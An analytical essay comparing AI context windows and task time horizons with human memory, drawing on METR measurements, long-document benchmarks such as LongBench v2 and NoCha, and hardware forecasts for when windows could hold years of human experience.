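METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. People with relevant skills do a set of tasks, and the time they take serves as a measure of difficulty. For each model, the researchers then fit a curve that relates its chance of success to that time:

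chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *β* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *β* is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one hour. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

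METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

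| Model | Year | Window (tokens) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 32,000 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 200,000 | 1 hour |
| o3 | 2025 | 200,000 | 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 200,000 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 | about a work week |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart, both had a 200,000-token window, but the later model's time horizon was more than five times as long. METR's 95% intervals for the two models, 32 to 106 minutes and 170 to 729 minutes, don't overlap, so the progress was real, and a longer window can't have caused it.

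The figures for 2026 are less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, wide enough to include a work week. Part of the model's gain might come from its window, which was five times as long as its predecessor's. But METR published its estimate three weeks before Anthropic made the million-token window generally available, and may have tested the model with a shorter one. The earlier task set had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Human times in the new set are also mostly estimates.

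The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, found that the time a task takes people predicts fairly well how hard it is for a model, though less well for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

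This pattern fits Douglas's 2024 view that reliability was the main obstacle to long tasks. If a model makes a fatal mistake with probability *ε* at each step, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *ε*) ≈ 0.69 / *ε*

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of the task a model can complete, with no change to the window. Kwa and colleagues likewise attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, and they did not list longer windows as a cause.

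Reliability can't be the whole explanation, though. If mistakes were random, a model would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at almost any task near its horizon. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks evidently required something it couldn't do. Models also became much better at using long inputs during 2025, as Epoch AI's 80% lengths showed. Opus 4.5 may have used 200,000 tokens better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and METR's trend doesn't distinguish the effect of that from the effect of fewer mistakes.

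Critics often object that METR's tasks need little accumulated context and so would hardly reveal a limit on it. METR largely agrees. It designs the tasks to be self-contained, and says that a new hire or freelancer could do a two-hour task in two hours. An engineer who already knows the project might need much less time. Searching 10 million words for planted sentences doesn't count as a long task, because many people could divide up the work. But METR's long tasks do build up context as the work proceeds. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where new problems "only make sense if you know what you already tried". The trend is therefore good evidence that models can keep track of their own work for longer, but weak evidence that they could take over a project with years of history.

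Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. The results are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Missing context is one possible reason, since employees' requests depend on earlier conversations and on code that the model has never seen. But real requests also tend to be vaguer than METR's tasks and harder to check. In METR's own update, models did badly at designing tests that its staff could use, which takes judgment about what makes a good test. Longer windows would help with missing context if somebody had written it down, but they would do little about the other problems.

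## How much a person can hold

Working memory holds about four items at a time, so in that sense Patel was right that he could not keep a million tokens in mind. Long-term memory is much larger and, by one well-known estimate, holds as much information as 250 million tokens of text. Comparisons of people and models on the same long texts give mixed results. In 2024, experts with about 15 minutes per question did slightly better than GPT-4o, but people who had read a whole novel judged statements about it far more accurately than GPT-4o did with the novel in its window.

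### Four items at a time

Working memory is what a person keeps ready for use while thinking, such as a phone number between reading it and dialing it. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) lowered the estimate to three to five, based on experiments that kept people from grouping the items or repeating them silently.

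But an item can contain a lot. Few people can remember the ten separate letters F, B, I, C, I, A, N, A, S and A after one glance, but an American can easily remember FBI, CIA and NASA. Psychologists call such a group a chunk. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A chess master put about 16 of some 24 pieces in the right places, and a beginner about four. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner. The master apparently had an ordinary working memory but saw familiar groups of pieces, and knew from long practice what each group contained.

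The capacity of working memory therefore can't be stated in tokens. Four items might be four digits, or four parts of a program that an engineer has maintained for years. Where a newcomer sees thousands of lines of refund code, the engineer can think of "the refund code" as one item, which brings to mind the currencies it handles and what broke the last time somebody changed it.

A context window is far better than human memory for new material with no familiar pattern. Hardly anyone could read the values of 50 variables once and then add up three of them from memory, but GPT-4o did this without a mistake in tests by Du and colleagues. For familiar material, a fair comparison must include the model's weights, because they do some of what long practice does for the chess master.

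### A billion bits, or far more

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) He used experiments in which people studied texts, pictures and other material and later took a test. He subtracted what they could have guessed without studying to find how much they had learned, then divided by the study time to get a rate. The rate was roughly one or two bits a second, even for very different kinds of material.

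A person who is awake 16 hours a day accumulates about 1.5 billion waking seconds in 70 years. At one or two bits a second, that is 1.5 to 3 billion bits, and allowing for forgetting reduces the total to around a billion. Landauer also estimated how much people must know to do the things they do from memory, and got a similar figure.

The billion bits an adult remembers equal, very roughly, 250 million tokens. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per letter, so a four-character token carries about four bits. A million-token window therefore holds about 0.4% as much as an adult remembers. By the same conversion, someone reading five tokens a second takes in about 20 bits a second and keeps only one or two. People remember a great deal because they have been learning for decades, even though they lose most of what they take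 in.

A later estimate is several hundred thousand times as high. In *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) measured synapses, the connections between nerve cells, in a tiny piece of rat brain. They could distinguish about 26 sizes, so a synapse could store log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. If a human brain has 100 trillion synapses and all of them work this way, it could store about 470 trillion bits.

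This is an estimate of what the brain could physically store, whereas Landauer estimated what people can show they have learned. He suspected that the brain has much more storage than it needs to hold the facts people learn, and that the surplus helps them recall those facts flexibly. His figure is the better one to compare with a context window, because it counts only information that a person can use. But he extrapolated it from short laboratory experiments to a whole life, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

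### Consolidation, forgetting and cues

A new memory is fragile and becomes stable over hours to years, partly during sleep, through a process called consolidation. Henry Molaison, the patient to whom Johnson compared the models of 2022, also lost memories from the years just before his operation, while older ones survived. The recent memories apparently still depended on the part of the brain that the surgeon removed. Consolidation also tends to keep the gist of an experience, drop the wording and connect the new memory with older ones. After a year of fixing refund bugs, for example, an engineer has a sense of where they usually come from, even without remembering each one.

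Text in a context window stays the same however long the session lasts and does not undergo consolidation. Compaction is a little like consolidation because it also keeps the gist, but it produces new text in the window and does not change the weights.

Forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved when he learned them again. He saved 58% after about 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. A context window has a clear advantage here, since it keeps the exact words until it is full or someone shortens the text. People also often remember things that never happened. In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Roediger and McDermott read people lists of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream". About 40% of the time, the listeners later recalled "sleep", which was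 not on the list.

Still, forgetting can be useful. A driver who remembered every past parking space equally well would have trouble finding the car today. In a context window, an abandoned plan is as easy to read as the plan that replaced it, so the model has to work out which one still applies.

People also need cues to recall much of what they know. In a 1966 experiment by Tulving and Pearlstone, students memorized words that belonged to categories, such as animals. Students who saw the category names during the test recalled many more words than those given a blank sheet, so the second group had stored words it couldn't recall without cues. A cue doesn't have to share any words with the memory. If a colleague mentions the warehouse, an engineer may suddenly remember that a software library failed on the warehouse's old computers, even if he never made a note of it or thought to look for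 one.

Attention does something similar when it compares a query with every key in the window. NoLiMa tested this kind of matching when the question and the relevant text share no words, and models did it badly in long texts. Attention can't reach anything outside the window, while a cue can remind a person of something from 20 years ago. But cues are unreliable, and the engineer may not think of the warehouse until after the meeting.

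### Eliav's effective context span

Eliav tried to put people and models on one scale. By this calculation, the amount of text a reader can take in and connect fell from about 16,000 tokens in 2004 to 1,800 in 2026, while the longest windows grew to 2 million. Eliav calls the human figure the effective context span and calculates it as

span = reading time in seconds × 5.28 × comprehension factor

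The most reliable part of the formula is 5.28, the number of tokens an adult reads per second. It comes from an average reading speed of 238 words a minute across 190 studies, at 1.33 tokens per word.

| Year | Reading time | Comprehension factor | Span (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1,515 seconds | 2.0 | 16,000 |
| 2022 | 593 seconds | 1.5 | 4,700 |
| 2026 | 284 seconds | 1.2 | 1,800 |

Eliav estimated the reading times, which nobody measured, from Gloria Mark's records of how long office workers stayed on one screen before switching to another. The average fell from 150 seconds in 2004 to 75 in 2012 and 47 in 2016, and stayed there until the data end in 2020. Mark regards this plateau as a new equilibrium. To convert screen visits into reading sessions, Eliav assumed that workers in 2004 returned to a document about ten times.

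The later figures need different assumptions. For 2020, Eliav assumes ten minutes of reading, or about 13 visits of 47 seconds. Workers would then have returned to a document more often than in 2004, although the paper describes their engagement as diminishing. The 284 seconds for 2026 equal only six visits, so the number of visits would have halved over six years for which there are no data. Eliav attributes the fall partly to the use of AI and admits that this makes the argument somewhat circular, because the paper then uses the result to measure a gap that AI creates. With the 2020 reading time and the 2022 factor, the span in 2026 would be about 4,750 tokens instead of 1,800.

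The comprehension factor is also an assumption, as Eliav acknowledges, and it seems to work in the wrong direction. It is meant to reflect that readers with more time reread difficult passages and so understand more text than they would cover in one pass. But the reading time already includes rereading. Someone who reads for 1,515 seconds gets through 8,000 tokens, and each passage read twice leaves less time for new ones. The factor could reasonably be 1 or less, but not 2. Eliav also calculates a version with a constant factor of 1, in which the span falls from 8,000 tokens to 1,500.

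The paper's yearly figures don't always follow from the formula either. The span given for 2020 is 9,000 tokens, but ten minutes of reading gives that number only with a factor of 2.8, which is higher than the factor for 2004.

Even with perfect data, the span would show only how much of a document an office worker typically reads in one sitting, not how much that person could read or what they know. Eliav's headline ratio of 1,111 to 1 divides the longest input that a model accepts by the average input that a person chooses to read. Eliav concedes that these are different kinds of quantity and relies on the direction of the trend, both for the main argument and for a theory about why people delegate ever easier tasks to AI. But the evidence that the span kept declining after 2020 is just as weak. A person who finishes a novel has taken in around 70 times the supposed span for 2026, usually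 over several days, and can still discuss the plot.

### Experts with 15 minutes

Tests in which people and models answer the same questions are more informative. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) contains 503 multiple-choice questions about reports, novels, manuals, conversations, tables and codebases. The texts range from 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000. University-educated people wrote the questions about documents they had read or used, and 24 experts from suitable fields tried to answer them. The experts could search the files, and after 15 minutes they could reply that they didn't know, which they did for 8% of the questions.

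The experts got 53.7% right, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4o, the best model that answered directly, scored 50.1%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned first, scored 57.7%. Later scores in the ranking on the *LongBench v2* website are higher. The last line of the table is Subquadratic's own result for its newest model.

| Player | All texts | Under 32,000 words | 32,000 to 128,000 | Over 128,000 |
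|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 53.7% | 47.2% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), direct | 50.1% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 40.2% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 57.7% | 62.6% | 53.5% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 63.3% | 67.2% | 56.3% | 71.0% |
| SubQ Savant (December 2026) | 68% | – | – | – |

The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than Savant, which is not among them. There is plenty of room for improvement, since Bai and colleagues found errors in only about 3% of a sample of their questions.

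Models are therefore ahead of the experts, but the experts had very little time to read. At 238 words a minute, a person reads about 3,600 words in 15 minutes, or 7% of the median text, which would take almost four hours to read in full. The gap was larger for codebases, which had a median length of 167,000 words. The experts typically spent 6.4 minutes on a codebase question, enough to read about 1,500 words, and got 44% right. An engineer who worked on the codebase every day would hardly have needed to search for the relevant files.

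The experts also had little reason to try harder. They earned 25 yuan, about $3.50, for each question they reviewed, whether or not they answered correctly, although those who repeatedly failed random checks lost their pay. On questions about several documents, they typically spent only 6.1 minutes per question and answered 36% correctly. So most of their wrong answers came from deciding too early or searching hastily, not from reaching the limit.

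The way Bai and colleagues selected questions lowered the human score further. If an expert answered correctly within three minutes, the question went back to its writer to be made harder, but a quick wrong answer didn't send it back. They also filtered questions using models, but a question had to go back only if three small models all got it right, and none of those three is in the table. The website also reports that people scored 100% on "easy" questions and 25.1% on "hard" ones, but these scores mean very little because the researchers used the experts' own answers to sort the questions.

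Search tools made up for some of the missing time. An expert could jump to a name or a figure in a 200,000-word report as quickly as in a short one, which helps explain why people did no worse on the longest texts than on the shortest. The mix of tasks also differs between the groups, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length. But search only helps someone who knows what to look for, and a person who has never read the report often doesn't. The 53.7% score is a reasonable estimate of how well an expert can answer a question about an unfamiliar document in a hurry, but a poor one of how well people understand long documents.

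### Readers of whole novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* introduced NoCha, a test made of 1,001 pairs of statements that people wrote about 67 books they had already read. Nearly all the books are novels published in 2023 or 2024. Each pair has one true statement and one false statement about the same event or character. The model receives the whole book, 127,000 tokens on average, and judges one statement at a time. It gets credit only if it judges both statements in a pair correctly, so guessing gives 25%.

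In the thriller *Safe and Sound*, Levi promises to kill anyone who hurts Grace, and Grace calls his brother to help her get rid of a body. One false statement about the book includes the promise but has Grace call Levi instead. GPT-4o correctly judged it false, but supported its answer with a sentence that isn't in the book. In a sample that the researchers checked, about 22% of GPT-4o's explanations for correct answers contained errors.

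To see how well people do, the researchers found a second reader for each of six books. These readers agreed with the original labels on 148 of 152 statements, or 97.4%. GPT-4o, the best model in June 2024, judged both statements correctly in 55.8% of pairs. This percentage is not comparable with the readers' 97.4%, which is based on individual statements.

| | Single statements | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
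| Readers | 97.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 55.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

The readers' 94.7% is 72 of 76 pairs, but the researchers describe disagreements in only two pairs, which would make it 74. People were far ahead of the models on either count. In one of the two pairs, the second reader was right, because the person who wrote the statements about *The Great Gatsby* had confused the book with the film. In the other, the second reader thought two characters had been engaged for three years instead of two. The book mentions this detail once, and a model with the book in its context window might well have found it.

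The other models did worse than GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4% of pairs right, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 48.1%, and no open model did better than guessing. In a sample of pairs sorted by the evidence needed, the six closed models averaged 59.8% when one or two sentences were enough and 41.6% when the evidence was spread through the book. They were therefore worst at connecting distant parts of a text, which is what advocates of long windows hope for most. Claude 3 Opus lost up to 44.5 points when it received a whole collection of short stories instead of only the relevant story.

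The test favored people in several ways. The statements were written by readers and so cover things that readers notice and remember. The people tested were frequent readers who had chosen the books themselves, and each book had only one second reader. Nothing suggests that they had a time limit, and they may have looked things up, since they were instructed to judge "based on your book". Most importantly, they had spent the eight to ten hours it takes to read an average book, and most had then had time to consolidate what they had read.

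The scores are also from 2024, when context windows had just become long enough for a novel. Readers then led GPT-4o by 39 points. Models have since improved a great deal on other texts of about this length, for example in the AA-LCR test, so the gap is probably much smaller today.

Both tests included GPT-4o, in slightly different versions, and guessing gives 25% in both. In LongBench v2, it scored less than 4 points below people who had a few minutes with an unfamiliar document. In NoCha, it scored 39 points below people who had read the whole book. The tests differ in other ways too, but time is the most obvious explanation for such a large difference. A company that needs an answer today about a contract nobody there has read faces a task like those in LongBench v2, where models have been ahead since 2024. Engineers who have maintained a program for years are closer to the readers in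 NoCha. But their knowledge took years of work to acquire, and a new colleague would have to start from the beginning, whereas any copy of a model can read a million tokens within minutes.

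## Forecasts of when a window could hold years of human experience

Three years of a person's reading and thinking come to about 44 million tokens by a low estimate, and 30 years come to about 4 billion by a high one. The best models of late 2026 accept a million tokens. In 2025 some people expected windows to hold years of experience soon, because windows were growing fast and computers with far more memory were on the way. Memory has since become a smaller obstacle than they assumed, but the windows of flagship models have hardly grown, and no public test shows a model learning a job from years of records.

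### A day of experience in tokens

One forecaster suggested in 2025 that a person might read or think about 40,000 tokens a day. At that rate, a person would go through 1.2 million tokens in a month, slightly more than a flagship model's context window holds, and about 44 million in three years.

Epoch AI arrived at more than twice as much. It assumed that someone reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers, and spends six hours at work thinking at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. That much thinking comes to 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch rounded the daily total of 90,000 tokens up to 100,000 and multiplied it by 360 days to get about 36 million tokens a year. This counts weekends and holidays as workdays. With 250 workdays and no rounding, the total would be 22.5 million. But as Epoch points out, people can often think faster than they talk.

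The blog post *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* gives the highest estimate, 381,000 tokens a day for someone who works with language, such as a software engineer.

| Activity | Assumption | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading at work | 4.7 hours at 260 words a minute | 98,000 |
| Television and social video | 5 hours at 150 words a minute | 59,000 |
| Music | 3 hours at 147 words a minute | 35,000 |
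| Leisure reading | 17 minutes at 238 words a minute | 5,000 |
| Conversation | 12,792 words spoken, twice as many heard | 51,000 |
| Silent inner speech | 40% of waking hours at 260 words a minute | 133,000 |

The author calls this an upper bound, and it does look high. It assumes that the engineer spends almost 13 hours a day on reading, video and music alone, and reads at work 365 days a year. In studies that used a beeper to interrupt people at random moments, people were talking silently to themselves only 20% to 23% of the time. Using 23% instead of 40% lowers the total to about 324,000.

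Other estimates cover a whole life. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025) that 100 million words is "roughly what a human hears in their lifetime". Over 70 years, that is 3,900 words a day, or about half an hour of talk, which is surely too low for most people. Lee replied that adults speak around 15,000 words a day, or 400 million in a lifetime, and presumably hear about as many. He guessed that everything people hear, read, see and otherwise sense would comfortably exceed a billion tokens. The 800 million words spoken and heard would already make 1.07 billion tokens.

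Screen recordings take many more tokens. Epoch assumed two pictures a second at 250 tokens each, or 500 tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens hold about half an hour of recording, and 10 million hold less than six hours. Ten billion would hold about eight months of an agent working day and night, or almost 700 eight-hour days of a person's work.

| Record | Tokens a day | A million tokens last | Tokens a year |
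|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and thinking, low estimate | 40,000 | 25 days | 15 million |
| Reading and thinking, Epoch AI | 100,000 | 10 days | 36 million |
| All language, high estimate | 381,000 | 2.6 days | 139 million |
| Screen, eight hours a day | 14.4 million | 33 minutes | 3.6 billion (250 days) |

The text estimates differ by a factor of almost ten, and the recording method can make an even larger difference. Most pictures of a screen are nearly identical to the one before. With one picture every ten seconds, a working day would take 720,000 tokens instead of 14.4 million and fit in a flagship model's context window. Recording at this rate might lose little information about an engineer's work but would lose a lot about a video editor's.

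### Crossing dates

If windows start at a million tokens and grow by a factor *g* each year, the time until they hold *N* tokens is

years = log(*N* / 1,000,000) / log *g*

At a growth rate of 30x a year, the window would reach 44 million tokens in 1.64 / 1.48, or 1.1 years. The table also includes a middle rate of tenfold every two years and a slow rate.

| Window | What it would hold | 30x a year | 3.2x a year | 1.8x a year |
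|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | Three years, low estimate | 1.1 years | 3.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 133 million | Amodei's 100 million words | 1.4 years | 4.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 1 billion | Lee's minimum for a lifetime | 2.0 years | 6.0 years | 11.8 years |
| 10 billion | Eight months of nonstop screen recording | 2.7 years | 8.0 years | 15.7 years |

Projected from December 2026, windows would reach 44 million tokens in January 2028 at the fastest rate, early 2030 at the middle rate and mid-2033 at the slowest. The fastest rate is Epoch's trend, which did not hold after 2025. Projected from mid-2025, it would have produced windows of that size by the summer of 2026. The slowest is the rate Eliav published for the years since 2017. It understates past growth, but flagship windows have grown even more slowly since 2025, and if they stay at a million tokens, they will never reach 44 million.

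*Why Context Windows Won't Save Us*, a post by samzliu, gives the middle rate, which is tenfold growth every two years. It equates a million tokens with about an hour of an agent's work. A year has 8,760 hours, so a window that holds a year would have to be roughly 10,000 times as long as a million-token window, which would take eight years at that rate. Samzliu develops memory software for agents and benefits if customers don't wait for longer windows, but the arithmetic is sound.

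The post cites METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete as support, and uses them to estimate that agents will be able to do year-long tasks in about 7.5 years. That forecast now looks much too slow, because the time horizon has reached about a work week and is growing roughly tenfold a year. If that trend held, it would reach 50 work weeks in about 1.7 years. Agents use notes, searches and summaries to get through long tasks, so they could well complete a year-long task before any context window holds a year of work.

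A few small companies already offer windows of 10 million tokens, which would hold 250 days of text at 40,000 tokens a day, or 100 days at Epoch's rate.

### The hardware forecast

The forecaster who suggested 40,000 tokens a day also argued that hardware would soon make very long windows affordable. A model's key-value cache has to fit in the fast memory of chips that work closely together. In early 2025 most companies ran models on servers with eight chips. Nvidia was replacing these with racks in which 72 chips work almost as one, and planned much larger systems. The forecaster expected models designed much like those of 2025 to learn a job from such windows, given more computing power and training that rewards good use of a long context.

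The table converts the forecast into tokens at 0.52 MB of memory per token, the figure for the largest Llama 3 model. It does not subtract the memory that the model's weights take up.

| Date | System | Fast memory | Tokens | Time at 40,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Eight-chip server | 0.64 to 1.44 TB | 1.2 to 2.8 million | 1 to 2 months |
| 2025 | 72-chip rack | 14 TB | 27 million | 1.9 years |
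| 2026 | 72-chip rack | 20 TB | 39 million | 2.7 years |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra system | 147 TB | 285 million | 19.5 years |

The forecast for 2026 was accurate. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reports that the first racks with Nvidia's new Rubin chips are reaching large cloud companies. Each chip has 288 GB of memory, so a rack of 72 has 20.7 TB. Three years of experience at 0.52 MB per token need about 23 TB, slightly more than one rack has.

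Nvidia lowered the memory bandwidth of each Rubin chip from 22 to 19.2 TB a second. With full attention, the model has to read the entire cache for each new token. Reading a chip's full 288 GB at that speed takes 15 milliseconds, so a rack with a full memory could write at most about 67 tokens a second. That is fast enough for most uses, but the rack would be serving a single user.

The forecast for 2028 is doubtful. In March 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin Ultra system for the second half of 2027, with 1 TB of fast memory in each package of chips, according to DatacenterDynamics, a trade news site. Lockwood's notes on the hardware list 2,304 memory stacks, 16 to a package, which makes 144 packages. At 1,024 GB each, they would have 147 TB in total. Nvidia's slides gave 150 TB in one place and 365 TB in another. The larger number probably includes slower memory.

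In July 2026 the analyst firm SemiAnalysis said that problems with a large circuit board had delayed Nvidia's Kyber rack by more than a year, to 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact," but didn't specify which roadmap it meant. The company had also reportedly halved the number of processor chips in each package.

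A memory shortage may matter more than the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, from August 2026, describes test versions with 192 or 256 GB per package instead of 1 TB. A rack of 144 packages would then have 28 or 37 TB, a fifth to a quarter of the 147 TB forecast for 2028. If Nvidia put 72 of them in its current rack, the total would be 14 or 18 TB, less than in the racks it is delivering now. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) also reports that Nvidia is moving to memory stacks with eight layers instead of 12. Nvidia hasn't confirmed these plans, but the 2028 forecast now looks unlikely to be met.

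This hardly matters for the length of windows. The forecaster had counted on more memory, and better model designs reduced the need for it by a factor of almost 600. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, so 44 million tokens would take up 39 GB, about half the memory of an H100. At that rate, a 2026 rack could store about 23 billion tokens, more than five times the highest estimate for 30 years of a person's life.

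With full attention over a context of 44 million tokens, the largest Llama 3 model would use about 450 times as much computation on attention as on everything else for each new token. Sparse attention greatly reduces this computation but doesn't eliminate it.

### How the forecasts turned out

Few people made forecasts precise enough to check. One exception is a 2023 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will a large language model with a context window*, about when a model with a window of at least 5 million tokens would be freely accessible to anyone. The median forecast from ten early forecasters was April 6, 2025, with a 50% chance that the date would fall between July 2024 and June 2026. Meta released Llama 4 Scout, with an advertised window of 10 million tokens, on April 5, 2025.

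Such a close match has to be partly luck, and Metaculus apparently didn't count Scout. The question was still open in the fall of 2025, and the Metaculus estimate had moved to January 30, 2026. Scout may not have counted because few people had the computers to run it on 5 million tokens, although anyone could download it. It also did badly on much shorter texts, so a correct forecast of its window would have been little guide to what it could do.

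Amodei said in the 2025 interview that "there's no reason we can't make the context length 100 million words today", and that the limit was the work of running such a model for customers. More than a year later, Anthropic's best public model had a window of a million tokens, less than a hundredth of that length. This doesn't prove him wrong, because he was describing what was possible and did not promise a product. But either the cost was harder to bring down than his remark suggests, or Anthropic saw too little benefit in a longer window to pay for it.

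In August 2024, Magic announced a model with a context window of 100 million tokens, enough for almost seven years at 40,000 tokens a day. The directory LLM Reference lists it as a research prototype that the company never released. Riley (2026) describes a newer candidate, 0GM-2.0, in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*. If "memory" means the context window and the comparison is with million-token models, the window would hold 120 million tokens, or about eight years at the same rate. But "memory" could also mean a store outside the window, which many agents already have.

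Predictions of unlimited context have been the least accurate. The post by samzliu describes an "implicit promise that infinite context is just around the corner". Every model that keeps the full text still has a limit, and the best models' limits are about the same as in 2024.

The forecaster behind the hardware argument also said that if useful context length failed to improve, the first public signs would probably appear in 2026. A skeptic in the same discussion doubted that models could then use more than a few hundred thousand tokens. Useful length did improve, as the best scores for telling eight similar passages apart at a million tokens roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026. But the improvement came within windows of the same length, and most models still lost accuracy well before a million tokens. At 4 million tokens, the main evidence is Subquadratic's own RULER score.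 The failure to improve has not appeared, but nobody has published a test of a leading model at 44 million tokens.

### Holding a record and learning from it

Patel pressed Amodei on this point in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel said that windows had stayed in roughly the same range for about two years and that people found models worse at considering everything in a very long context. Amodei answered that this was "an engineering and inference problem", not a research problem. Quality may fall if a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers long ones, and the remedy is to train on longer ones.

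Experiments with small models partly support him, since training made them much better at using long inputs. But training on very long inputs takes a lot of computation, and Patel suggested that the same amount of computation would cover fewer examples. A single text of 44 million tokens is as long as almost 690 texts of 64,000 tokens, the length on which DeepSeek trained its sparse attention, and it would need more computation for attention than all of those texts together.

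Practice on long tasks also takes time. At 100 tokens a second, a model needs five days to write 44 million tokens, and a developer may have to wait until the end to learn whether the attempt succeeded. Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who said experiments are much harder to repeat when a model takes three hours to respond than when it answers at once, and called this "the strongest case for long timelines". Developers can run many attempts in parallel, but they need the results of one round before they can plan the next.

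The forecaster reasonably answered worries about accuracy by pointing out that a person who read a book a year ago has forgotten nearly all of its words but may have kept the skills it taught. A model that is learning a job likewise doesn't need to find every sentence in its record, as long as its work improves. Needle tests are too strict by this standard. They also miss cases where a model finds a rule but misapplies it, as all the models tested on CL-bench often did. A suitable test would give a model a year of real work records and compare its performance with that of an employee who had spent the year on the job.

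Amodei came close to predicting when a window could hold years of human experience. Patel asked him when an AI that had worked with Patel for six months would be as good as a human video editor with the same experience. Amodei guessed one to three years, with about even odds, and thought there was a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within one or two years. Neither period has ended. He also described learning within the window as "a little weaker and a little short term" compared with learning on the job, and said a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. That agrees with the estimates above, which range from 2.6 to 25 days.

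*How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* argues that because a model has a fixed number of layers, it may hold two facts without being able to follow the chain of links between them. If each layer could double the length of the chain, 32 layers would be enough for 2³², or 4.3 billion, links, about as many as there are tokens in the post's 30-year life. That is a theoretical maximum, and the author thinks current models may manage only about ten steps for each token they write. Writing out their reasoning gives models more steps, but they still have to find the right chain.

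Even a model that used its record perfectly would learn separately from its other copies. A hundred copies at 40,000 tokens a day would accumulate 1.5 billion tokens a year, far too many to fit in one copy's 44-million-token window. Training could combine their experience in one set of weights, but long windows offer no simple way to do this. People can't merge their memories either, so this limit would remove one of AI's potential advantages over people but wouldn't put it behind them.

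## Whether longer context would reverse who is better at what

Missing context explains part of people's remaining lead on large projects, but it explains few of the failures in recent trials of AI on real work. Models overtook people in much of mathematics in 2026 while the context windows of flagship models stayed at about a million tokens. Models still fall short on office work even when they have all the relevant files. Longer context would probably narrow the gap without closing it. It could have a larger effect on who directs the work, because a manager can't read everything an agent has read.

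### The argument and what it assumes

The case for a reversal has three premises:

1. People lead on large, connected projects because they hold more of the relevant context.
2. Models will come to hold more of that context than people do, and to use it at least as well.
3. No other human advantage matters as much.

If all three claims are true, models will overtake people on such projects. Patel's 2024 remark that he couldn't keep a codebase in mind supports only the claim about holding a project in mind.

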